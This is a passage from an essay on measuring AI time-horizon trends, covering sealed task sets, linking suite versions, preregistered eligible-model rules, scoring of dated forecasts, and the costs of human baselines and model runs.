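Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early 2026, a set meant to last 24 months would need tasks of about 770 hours if horizons double every 4 months, but only about 130 hours if they double every 7 months. By November, leading horizons had reached about a work week, as Faisal reported, which raises the requirement further:

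| Time until the set's last use | From 12 hours, doubling every 7 months | From 12 hours, doubling every 4 months | From 40 hours, doubling every 7 months | From 40 hours, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 hours | 34 hours | 72 hours | 113 hours |
| 12 months | 39 hours | 96 hours | 131 hours | 320 hours |
| 24 months | 129 hours | 768 hours | 431 hours | 2,560 hours |

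The largest figure is about 15 months of full-time work. These lengths are minimums, because a model with a 770-hour horizon still solves half of the 770-hour tasks. To locate the horizon well, the group also needs tasks that the model usually fails. With a success curve of slope 1, the success rate falls to 20% at four times the horizon, or about 3,100 hours. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a 4-month doubling time, the 24-month requirement would range from about 340 to 4,200 hours.

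The group therefore has to guess the doubling time in order to build the set that will measure it. If it plans for a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 4, a set built to last 24 months from a 12-hour horizon will last only about 14. The set lasts the shortest time when progress is fast, which is also when readers most need a reliable measurement.

Shorter periods make the guess less important. The two doubling times give task lengths that differ by a factor of 6 over 24 months, but only 1.6 over six months. A group could therefore build a new set every six months. It must finish and seal the next set before it opens the current one, so that its choices are independent of the results.

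This schedule would need a lot of staff. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described January's expanded suite as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would alone take at least 3,200 hours.

Cotra guessed in March that by the end of 2026 models would have time horizons of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task, but wondered whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work. A typical one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among several people. Longer projects usually can be divided, so a model that can do each part may only need a way to coordinate them. The difficulty of a long project may therefore depend more on how easily it can be divided than on how many hours it takes, which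 is another reason for the plan to set an upper limit on the horizons it reports.

### Changing the tasks without breaking the trend

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US school testing program with reading trends going back to 1971, is a cautionary example of changing a test. Its design changed for 1986. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a move from three testing periods in the school year to one in the spring. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that reading scores then appeared to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds.

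Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of experts blamed the large declines in 1986 reading scores on changes in the test's design and administration. One member, Harvard's Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real. NAEP tested students again in 1988 to find out whether they were. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined only slightly in 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop in scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

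NAEP officials never fully understood the 1986 results and left them out of the long-term trend. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) describes a study that advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

A group measuring AI can't follow that advice literally, because models outgrow the measure. It can instead keep some anchor tasks in successive versions of the suite and compare scores on those. The NAEP case shows that the testing conditions for anchor tasks must also stay the same. For an AI model, these include the scaffold, token budget and prompt wording. When METR ran its original tasks under both its old and new testing software, average scores were higher with the old software on 51 tasks and with the new on 31. Only 3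 tasks showed a statistically significant difference.

Next year's models may have trained on this year's anchor tasks, a problem that school tests avoid because next year's 9-year-olds won't have seen this year's questions. The group can get around this by rerunning older models on the new set. An older model stays the same unless its developer changes it, and it cannot have trained on tasks written after its release. Open-weight models are especially useful because no developer can withdraw them. The older models must be able to solve some of the new tasks, so the group needs to regularly choose newer models to rerun.

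Some overlap is necessary even when the group divides one pool of tasks at random. Suppose each set has 60 tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 100 hours, with a success curve of slope 1 and six attempts per task, correlated at 0.7. The difference between one model's horizons on two such sets has a standard error of about two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6. If horizons double every 4 months, that error is equivalent to nearly three months of progress.

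Equating converts results from one version of a test to the scale of another. A simple method uses models measured on both versions and fits

log₂(old horizon) = A + B × log₂(new horizon)

choosing A and B so that the converted horizons have the same average and spread as the old ones. With the seven models for which METR published horizons on both the original suite and version 1.1, B comes out at about 0.79. One doubling on the new suite is then worth 0.79 doublings on the old one. Converting the new doubling time of 131 days gives 131 / 0.79, or about 166 days, almost exactly the 165 days that METR found with the original suite.

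This calculation depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, which are much weaker than the other five models. Without them, B is 0.94. A group should therefore use models from across the whole range of ability to link its sets, and publish the uncertainty in the conversion. Equating cannot show which scale is better, though METR thinks its new suite is an improvement. The plan should state which version provides the scale, and the group should publish the unconverted figures as well.

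First Proof had no such link between batches, and several things changed at once:

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the tests | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal | Four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection | Scores from −1 to 1, with penalties for wrong answers |
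| Best system | No official grade | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The June score comes from *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). First Proof (2026) describes the October score as two more correct answers than the same team's system gave in the previous batch, which implies a June score of 7. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The systems very probably improved, since the problems allowed longer proofs, but the scores alone cannot show how fast. Running June's systems on October's problems under the same grading would have given a much better estimate of the rate of improvement.

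### When to retire and publish a set

The plan should give each set a retirement date. The group can retire a set once it has tested all the models for that set's period and linked the set to the next one. It should retire a set early if many of the tasks leak, or if leading models solve nearly all of the longest ones.

After retiring a task set, the group should publish the tasks, scoring programs, human times, salts and transcripts. Readers can then check the hashes and look for faulty tasks. First Proof, for example, published its problems, human and AI solutions, source code, referee reports, costs and logs on the same day it announced the third-batch results.

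Outsiders can also test their own systems on a published set, but those results are less reliable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a test of its own system on the third batch, run after the solutions came out. The test left the mathematicians' registered statements out of the input so that the system would not see the intended answers. A second language model graded the results against the published answers but did not review the proofs. A trend group should keep such scores out of its main series.

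Publishing old tasks also gives developers examples of what the next set will look like. Keeping them private would reduce that risk, but readers could not check the group's work. Full publication is probably worth the risk if each set is used only once, with an exception for tasks that would help attackers, such as some cybersecurity problems, which an outside auditor could check instead. With new sets every six months, the schedule could look like this:

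| Date | Seal | Open and test | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Set 1 | – | Hashes for set 1 |
| July 2027 | Set 2 | Set 1, on models released January to June | Hashes for set 2 and results for set 1 |
| January 2028 | Set 3 | Set 2, on models released July to December and several from the first half of the year | Hashes for set 3, results for set 2, and all of set 1 |

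## Testing the trend on models released after the plan

Sealed tasks stop a group from picking tasks to suit its results, but most points on an AI trend line come from models whose abilities the group already knows. For example, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems, all of which METR had published by May 2026. A group writing a plan now can use those results to decide what to expect, but it can confirm a trend only with models released after the plan, because it could register a start date and curve that it knows will give a particular answer on the existing results.

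### Planning with results already known

A plan for old results is still worth writing if it lists what staff have seen and which analyses they have tried. The group can also choose some methods by a criterion that does not depend on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that estimating horizons does not involve release dates. The group can therefore choose its success curve by how well it predicts results on left-out tasks, without fitting a trend line. Staff who remember the horizons might guess which curve makes progress look faster, but a written criterion makes it hard for them to act on that guess.

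The time window has no such protection, and checks on known models can be falsely reassuring. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that growth since 2023 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%. By January 2026, according to METR's figures, growth since 2023 was 18% faster than growth since 2019 on the original tasks and 50% faster on the revised suite.

A group can also run older models on newly sealed tasks, and the plan can commit the group to an analysis before those results exist. If the old trend reappears, the original tasks probably weren't a lucky selection. This doesn't test the choice of time window, because staff already know roughly how strong each model is and when it came out.

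Old results are most useful as the basis for a prediction. Suppose the group starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and expects a doubling every 4 months, with an error of half a doubling for each model. It could register a prediction that a frontier model released on July 1, 2027 will have a horizon between about 70 and 285 hours. If the model falls outside that range, the group can't change the trend line to fit it.

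### Committing to the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested a similar idea in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They were concerned that researchers who use a language model to measure something, for example by classifying documents, can reword the prompt or change the settings until the model's answers support the desired conclusion. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because researchers can privately try different prompts and settings on an existing model before they register a plan.

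Under this protocol, researchers use current models to settle the procedure, then register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompt to that model.

Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to measure how well this works. In one, models labeled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so none of them should be AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time.

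They tried 11 configurations on each of 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts contained a hint, such as that polished wording was possible evidence of AI or that a diet intervention was promising. Other configurations gave worked examples, changed the randomness of the output, or presented ten items at once. The team counted a configuration as successful manipulation if the model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration passed the threshold on the next model.

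| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Expected if results on successive models were unrelated | 88% | 76% |
| Failed to carry over in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The fourth row is calculated from the full results that Thomas and colleagues publish. About 12% of all valid review results and 24% of all valid diary results passed the threshold. If passing on one model did not change the chance of passing on the next, about 88% of the manipulated review results and 76% of the manipulated diary results would fail to carry over.

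For the diaries, the protocol did about as well as this benchmark, which suggests that many of the "manipulated" results were luck. With 100 pairs, a result had to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. Exposing luck is still valuable, since p-hacking often means picking the luckiest result. For the reviews, some manipulation transferred. Presenting ten reviews at once pushed three successive models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, over the threshold.

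The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had manipulated the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of earlier models, so the team added it later. Using the next most recent model, GPT-5.3, doesn't change the conclusion, because all five configurations that had manipulated it failed on Grok 4.20. Still, seven results from one pair of models are weak evidence. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 49% to 97%.

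A determined researcher might register whichever configuration works best on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often. Either way, at least 60% of the manipulated results failed to carry over. Within a single developer's models, the figure was at least 50%, though those samples were small. The protocol also preserved real effects. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

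The researcher has to commit to one configuration before the model appears. Waiting for a newer model without this commitment would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration were still open to manipulation by at least one of the 11 configurations.

The experiment covers only two tasks, each with two possible answers and 100 items. A more basic limitation is that Thomas and colleagues studied manipulated prompts, while the main concern with an AI trend is the choice of task suite. A prompt tuned to one model may fail on the next, but a task suite that favors newer models will probably favor the next one too. For example, the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March had lengthened the horizons of strong models, and it would have lengthened the next strong model's horizon as well. Testing on later models can expose a window or curve that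 happened to fit noise in the old results, but not a bias that affects every new model in the same way.

A failed prediction about a trend is also harder to interpret, because the pace of AI progress can change, whereas the true share of AI-written reviews stays at zero whichever model labels them.

### Writing an eligible-model rule

The group also needs to avoid choosing among the new models. METR's log shows how a series can develop gaps. Between February 20 and May 8, 2026, METR added five models to its page. The page also lists three recent models without horizons, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. By Thomas and colleagues' dates, all three came out in the second half of April, shortly before METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR says in general that its capacity is limited, but it doesn't give a reason for each missing horizon, so readers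 can't tell whether it ran out of staff time or the models were too strong for the tasks.

Thomas and colleagues recommend a rule precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies. They suggest naming the eligible model families, setting thresholds such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance how to treat a new family. Their own rule excluded small and special-purpose models and required models to be listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. If several came out at once, the one listed first would count.

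Even this rule left some room for argument. It covered "mid-tier" models, and the team included Claude Opus 4.7. In dprkay's grouping, Opus was Anthropic's largest model family until Mythos, so whether it was mid-tier depends on whether it is classified before or after Mythos.

The plan also needs to define "released." According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first gave that model to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying users and developers over the following days. A few days hardly affect the trend's slope, but they can determine whether a model launched in late December belongs in this year's analysis or next year's. The definition should also cover early versions, since METR's log includes an "early" version of Claude Mythos Preview.

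A rule for frontier models released in 2027 could read:

> To be eligible, a model must first become available to any paying customer through a public API in 2027. That day is its release date, and early or limited releases do not count. The developer must be Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, or have had a model in the top ten of the Epoch Capabilities Index on January 1, 2027. On the release date, the developer's documentation must describe the model as the developer's most capable general-purpose model. If a developer releases two such models within 30 days, only the first counts. The group will announce whether a model is eligible within 14 days of its release and before testing it. An outside referee who has not seen any scores will settle disputes. Eligible models that the group does not test will stay on the published list, marked as missing.

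The 30-day limit handles clusters such as GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which came out two days apart. Counting the first model lets the group decide immediately, without waiting for the developer's next release. The index ranking uses scores from before the year begins, so a developer can't drop out of the analysis because its new model scores poorly. A rule that admitted only record-breaking models would exclude disappointing ones and make progress look steadier than it was.

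The group should try the rule before registering it. Two outsiders could apply it separately to every release from 2026 and compare their lists. Any disagreement would point to wording that needs work, and the length of the lists would show how many models to expect in a year.

### What a year of new models can show

The number of eligible models limits what the group can learn. Suppose eight frontier models appear at even intervals, the first on the first day of the year and the last on the last day. Suppose also that their horizons scatter around the true trend line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The standard error of the slope is then

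0.5 / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 0.5 / 11.1 ≈ 0.045 doublings a month

A 4-month doubling time is 0.250 doublings a month, and a 7-month doubling time is 0.143. The difference of 0.107 is 2.4 standard errors. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, including the 3.6 months reported in November and METR's January figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023.

| Doubling times compared | 8 models in one year | 16 models in one year | 16 models in two years |
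|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 months | 5.6 standard errors | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| 4 and 7 months | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 and 4 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 3.6 and 4.3 months | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

A group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With eight models, it has about a 66% chance of distinguishing a true doubling time of 4 months from one of 7 months, and a 17% chance of distinguishing 3.6 months from 4.3. The 66% chance falls to about 50% if the group has to estimate the scatter from the same eight models. Waiting a second year helps much more than testing twice as many models in the first, because the two trend lines keep moving apart.

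A twofold speed-up would be much easier to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested a speed-up of about that size, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. If a similar change appeared in the horizons of public models, a year of results would probably reveal it.

Registering the trend line's starting level as well as its slope can add precision. If the group knew the starting level exactly, the standard error would fall from 0.045 to about 0.025. But the group knows it only from earlier measurements, and if it is uncertain by half a doubling, the standard error falls only to 0.040.

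METR's public estimates allow a rough check of the assumed scatter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out between February 2025 and February 2026. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons on version 1.1 of the suite leaves a scatter of about 0.3 doublings. The scatter is about 0.2 doublings on the original suite, with Opus 4.6 replaced by xAI's Grok 4, whose horizon *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives as 1 hour 50 minutes. Six points can't determine the scatter precisely, and 0.5 doublings is still compatible with the first set. These models were also all at or near the frontier, and a rule that admits every major developer's best model would probably produce more scatter.

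The points lie surprisingly close to the line, given that METR's error bars imply a standard error of about half a doubling for each model. This is probably because the models all take the same tasks and so share much of the error. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the horizons rise together and the scatter stays small.

A shared error distorts the slope only if it affects weak and strong models differently, such as when it grows with task length. Suppose the human times are accurate for the short tasks, but the last model's horizon is too long because the longest tasks take less time than recorded. A suitable size for the error is the 36% reduction in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon that Alexander Barry estimated for METR (2026). The last model's horizon would then be 0.64 doublings too long, and a true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 3.3 months when measured from the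 first model to the last.

That is an error of 0.054 doublings a month, larger than the standard error of 0.045, and testing more models on the same tasks would not reduce it. If errors of this size are typical and can occur in either direction, the combined uncertainty is about 0.07. The gap between doubling times of 4 and 7 months then shrinks from 2.4 standard errors to 1.5. A group should therefore include uncertainty about its tasks, as well as the scatter, when it calculates what a year of data can show.

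### Forecasts with dates

People have already tested AI trends on future models less strictly, by publishing dated forecasts. These forecasts usually don't fix the tasks, models or analysis in advance, but their authors can't change the predicted number after seeing the result.

The oldest of these tests uses the trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to 13 models in March 2025, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. The table below projects that growth rate forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR later estimated at 56 minutes on the original task suite and 60 minutes on version 1.1.

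| Model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ predicted | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 66 minutes | 94 minutes | 1.4 | Original |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 95 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.4 | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 136 minutes | 289 minutes | 2.1 | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 | Version 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, measured by November 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours | 5 | November 2026 |

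The seven-month pace was clearly too slow. METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to roughly one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported that figure. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 falls within that range. The evidence from the original suite alone was weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 was about one doubling above the prediction, which is only 1.5 standard errors given an error of half a doubling at each end. METR had changed the tasks by the time the gap was unmistakable.

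Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated that horizons would pass one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That forecast already looks too late. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, which would happen by early 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling and by mid-2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months. Horizons would pass one month in late 2028, the early end of the forecast, only if the doubling time slowed to about 11 months.

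Forecasts of very fast progress have failed too. In August 2025, Greenblatt recalled arguments that horizons could have reached 8 hours by then. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter replying to tdo pointed out that AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, included a curve with an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's, in February 2026, was still a little over an hour.

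In late 2025, a METR staff member informally polled colleagues about what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest METR had published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the end-of-2026 horizon would pass 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median of about 22 hours. The November figure that Faisal relayed, about a work week, is above both thresholds.

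In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. On March 5, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure horizons that long. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

So far, the January forecast looks better than the revision. The November figure is 0.7 doublings above the January median but 1.3 doublings short of 100 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would pass 100 hours in about April 2027. The revision relied heavily on one new model whose estimate had a very wide interval. The year isn't over, though, and METR may not publish its estimates for December's models until well into 2027. METR took almost two months to publish its estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

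A suite's upper limit can also prevent anyone from scoring a forecast. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, published on April 7, before METR had measured the model, Donahue (2026) used other capability scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR added its estimate on May 8, with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. With that suite, a true horizon of 16 hours would have been hard to distinguish from one of 30 hours.

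A change of suite creates a different problem, because the forecast and the outcome may no longer refer to the same quantity. When METR updated its suite in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%. If the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November had the same effect on the strongest models, 40 hours on the new suite would correspond to about 26 hours on the old one. That would change some of the verdicts:

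| Forecast | Prediction | If 40 hours is comparable | If 26 hours is comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 trend | About 8 hours in November 2026 | 5 times too low | 3 times too low |
| METR staff, late 2025 | 68% chance of passing 16 hours, 29% of passing 32 | Both happened | Only the first happened |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median of 24 hours | At the 80th percentile | Close to the median |
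| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | 1.3 doublings short | 2 doublings short |

The new suite could also have shortened horizons, which would bring the March forecast closer to the truth. METR's staff had foreseen the problem and gave their question only about a 60% chance of having a clear answer.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by naming the version of the suite, the cut-off for a model's release, and the method for converting results if the tasks change. The old tasks are too short to measure a 32-hour horizon, so forecasters can't just ask for a score on those, but they can ask for models measured on both versions. If Claude Opus 4.6 also has a horizon of about 12 hours on the November suite, there is less reason to adjust the 40-hour figure. If its horizon there is 18 hours, the figures in the last column are closer to correct.

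## What the commitments cost

A group could register a plan with a few weeks of staff time, while sealed tasks long enough to test the newest models could cost millions of dollars. Most of the difference comes from paying people to do the long tasks so that the group can time them.

### The plan and the code

Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, asked 355 researchers, mostly psychologists, how preregistration affects their work. Of these, 299 had published preregistered studies. The other 56 had not, and described the effects they expected. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 means no effect and lower numbers mean more stress or a longer project.

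| Aspect of the work | With experience | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Preparatory work, such as pilot studies | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Work-related stress | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Total project duration | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Researchers with experience of preregistration thought it made their projects longer, but 88% would recommend it, compared with 45% of those without experience. The 45% figure is weak evidence, because fewer than 3% of the researchers invited to that group responded. The survey also recorded impressions rather than hours, so it can't show how much time a plan adds. Some of the extra work is also what makes a plan useful, and one respondent wrote that preregistration "improves quality, which causes more work, as it should be".

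The evidence from economics is indirect. About half of the researchers who register trials with the American Economic Association skip the optional detailed plan, perhaps because it takes a lot of work, though some may want to remain free to choose their analysis later.

A reasonable guess is that two people in a group measuring AI trends could write a full plan in a month. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed throughout this section, their 320 hours would cost $32,000. Later rounds would cost less because the group could reuse most of the plan. Staff can write the plan while others prepare the tasks, so it need not delay the results.

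Freezing the code is cheaper still for a group like METR, which already publishes its analysis code. Packaging the software and testing it on simulated data might take another 160 hours, or $16,000. The group would also have to spend time on amendments whenever it found an error in the frozen code.

### Prices of baselines, tasks and runs

Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original suite, and 286 of those attempts succeeded. The 558 attempts account for nearly all of the 2,529 hours of human work, because attempts at the shortest tasks take only seconds. That is about 4.5 hours per attempt, or almost 9 hours per success.

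One of the paper's authors wrote in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining. If that sum covers the same attempts, it comes to about $60 an hour. This is consistent with the minimum pay of $50 an hour that Lee (2026) reports for METR in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

Longer tasks may cost more per hour. A METR staff member estimates in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* that 3,200 hours of baselines on 32-hour tasks would easily cost over a million dollars, or more than $310 an hour. The post doesn't break down that figure, but it assumes specialists.

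Writing the tasks can cost more than timing people on them. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work, though he did not give a price. Staff can adapt work that people have already done instead of inventing a task from scratch, but they still have to convert it to run in their testing software.

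Rein also said that METR had been allowing models about 8 million tokens per attempt, and that on longer tasks this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. A person paid $50 an hour would earn $400 for an eight-hour task, so the tokens would cost at most $40, or $5 per million. At that price, an attempt using all 20 million tokens allowed in the sample plan would cost up to $100.

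Model runs could still become the larger expense, because the group pays for human baselines once but pays for runs with every new model. Suppose a run costs a tenth as much as a human baseline. Six runs on each of five models then cost as much as three baselines, and six runs on each of eight models cost 60% more than that. Rein expects runs on very long tasks to become expensive.

### The shortage of measured human times

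In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Rein explained that long tasks need people with more specialized skills, who charge more and fail more often, and that bonuses for success encourage people to abandon hard tasks for ones they can finish. Recruitment will get harder as tasks get longer because, as Lee points out, many programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one task.

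Money alone probably doesn't explain why 26 tasks went unmeasured. If those tasks averaged 16 hours, three baselines for each would take about 1,250 hours and cost $125,000. If half the attempts failed, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the cost would be $250,000. That is more than the $150,000 METR had already spent, but a funder could cover it. The METR author who gave the $150,000 figure also wanted baselines on every task, but expected METR to move to a different kind of safety argument before it had them.

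The missing times did little harm at first. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* removed every task with an estimated time from the 2025 data, and the forecast for month-long tasks barely moved, possibly because models almost never solved those tasks, so errors in their recorded lengths hardly affected the fitted curves. The paper warned that this might not hold for later models. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was solving most of METR's long tasks, so the errors now matter more. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer, so the shortage of measured times has probably continued.

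### A worked budget

A task set meant to last two years from a 12-hour horizon needs tasks of about 770 hours if horizons double every four months. Three baselines for one such task would cost

3 × 770 hours × $100 = $231,000

At METR's minimum of $50 an hour the figure is about $116,000, and at $310 an hour it is about $716,000.

For a whole set, suppose the group spreads 60 tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale, starting at one minute, and gets three successful baselines for each. The cost then depends mostly on the longest task:

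| Longest task | Human time | Cost of baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2,100 hours | $210,000 |
| 770 hours | 13,000 hours | $1.3 million |
| 3,100 hours | 46,000 hours | $4.6 million |

The first row is close to the amount of human work in METR's original paper. In the second row, about 90% of the hours come from the 13 longest tasks.

A full budget for the 770-hour set also needs assumptions about writing and running the tasks. The one below allows 80 hours to write each task and six attempts per task on each of eight models:

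| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Registered plan and frozen code | $48,000 |
| Writing 60 tasks | $480,000 |
| Three successful baselines per task | $1.3 million |
| Failed baselines, if half of attempts fail | Up to $1.3 million |
| Model runs at $100 each | $290,000 |
| Total | $2.1 million to $3.4 million |

The cost of the runs is the least certain estimate. A limit of 20 million tokens may be far too low for a task that takes a person months. If each run cost a tenth as much as a human attempt, the runs would cost $2.1 million in total instead of $290,000.

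Most of this money pays for measuring long tasks, whether or not the group seals them. Sealing adds the cost of secure storage, perhaps an outside custodian, and replacing tasks sooner. A group that publishes each set after one use has to write nearly all of the next one, whereas METR carried most of its original tasks into version 1.1. The extra cost is limited because the longest tasks are the most expensive, and at the current pace they will become too easy for models within a year or two anyway. The many short tasks are cheap to time again.

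### What cheaper choices give up

Expert estimates are the most obvious way to save money. By Alexander Barry's figures, they are only slightly noisier than single human attempts, with 80% falling within a factor of 4 of the true length instead of 3. If errors are independent, averaging n attempts narrows the factor to 3^(1/√n), and averaging n estimates narrows it to 4^(1/√n). For a 770-hour task, with ten hours of work per estimate:

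| Source of the human time | Cost | 80% of results fall within |
|---|---|---|
| One expert estimate | $1,000 | A factor of 4 |
| Three expert estimates | $3,000 | A factor of 2.2 |
| One baseline | $77,000 | A factor of 3 |
| Three baselines | $231,000 | A factor of 1.9 |

On these figures, three estimates are better than one baseline and cost about 4% as much. However, Barry's figures come from much shorter tasks, and experts asked about a five-month project may all underestimate how long it will take. Averaging their estimates wouldn't remove that shared error, and if the error grows with task length, it would change the doubling time. Unlike an estimate, a successful baseline also proves that a person can complete the task as written.

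A sensible compromise is to collect three estimates for every long task, measure a few tasks chosen at random, and use the measurements to correct the other estimates. Measuring three of the 13 longest tasks would cost about $270,000 on average, compared with $1.2 million for all of them. Measuring three could reveal a large error shared by the estimates, but not a small one.

Running fewer attempts per task loses little precision. With the correlation of 0.7 assumed earlier, six attempts at a task give as much information as 1.33 independent attempts, and two give as much as 1.18. Going from six to two therefore cuts the cost of the runs by two-thirds and widens the error from this source by only about 6%. But the group would learn less about how reliable a model is on each task, and would have fewer transcripts in which to find cheating.

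Using fewer tasks is more damaging. The METR author estimated that cutting the original suite from 170 tasks to 32 would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (√(170/32)). The 32 tasks were also too hard for models before GPT-4, so the trend would cover only about a third of the original period. Together, the two changes would widen the error bars on the slope almost sevenfold. In an early METR chart based on a few models released within six months of each other, projecting the trend one year ahead gave horizons from 30 minutes to two years.

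Shorter tasks are cheap (three baselines of a 30-minute task cost $150), but they can't replace long ones. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so adding tasks in that range gives little information about a model's horizon. Short tasks also can't set an upper limit on a strong model's horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. A group that can't afford long tasks can still measure weaker models, but it should report only a lower limit for the strongest ones.

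### Costs other than money

A held-out suite can become too easy before the group opens it. In the Filan interview, Rein projected from the faster trend that horizons would reach 8 hours in spring 2026 and 16 hours in the fall. Measured horizons reached 12 hours in February and about 40 by November. A group that built its tasks around his projection would have made them less than half as long as needed.

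More money doesn't fully solve this, because a person needs about 4.6 months of full-time work to finish a 770-hour task. If horizons double every four months, they will more than double before the baseline is finished. Expert estimates may therefore be the only practical choice for the longest tasks, even for a well-funded group.

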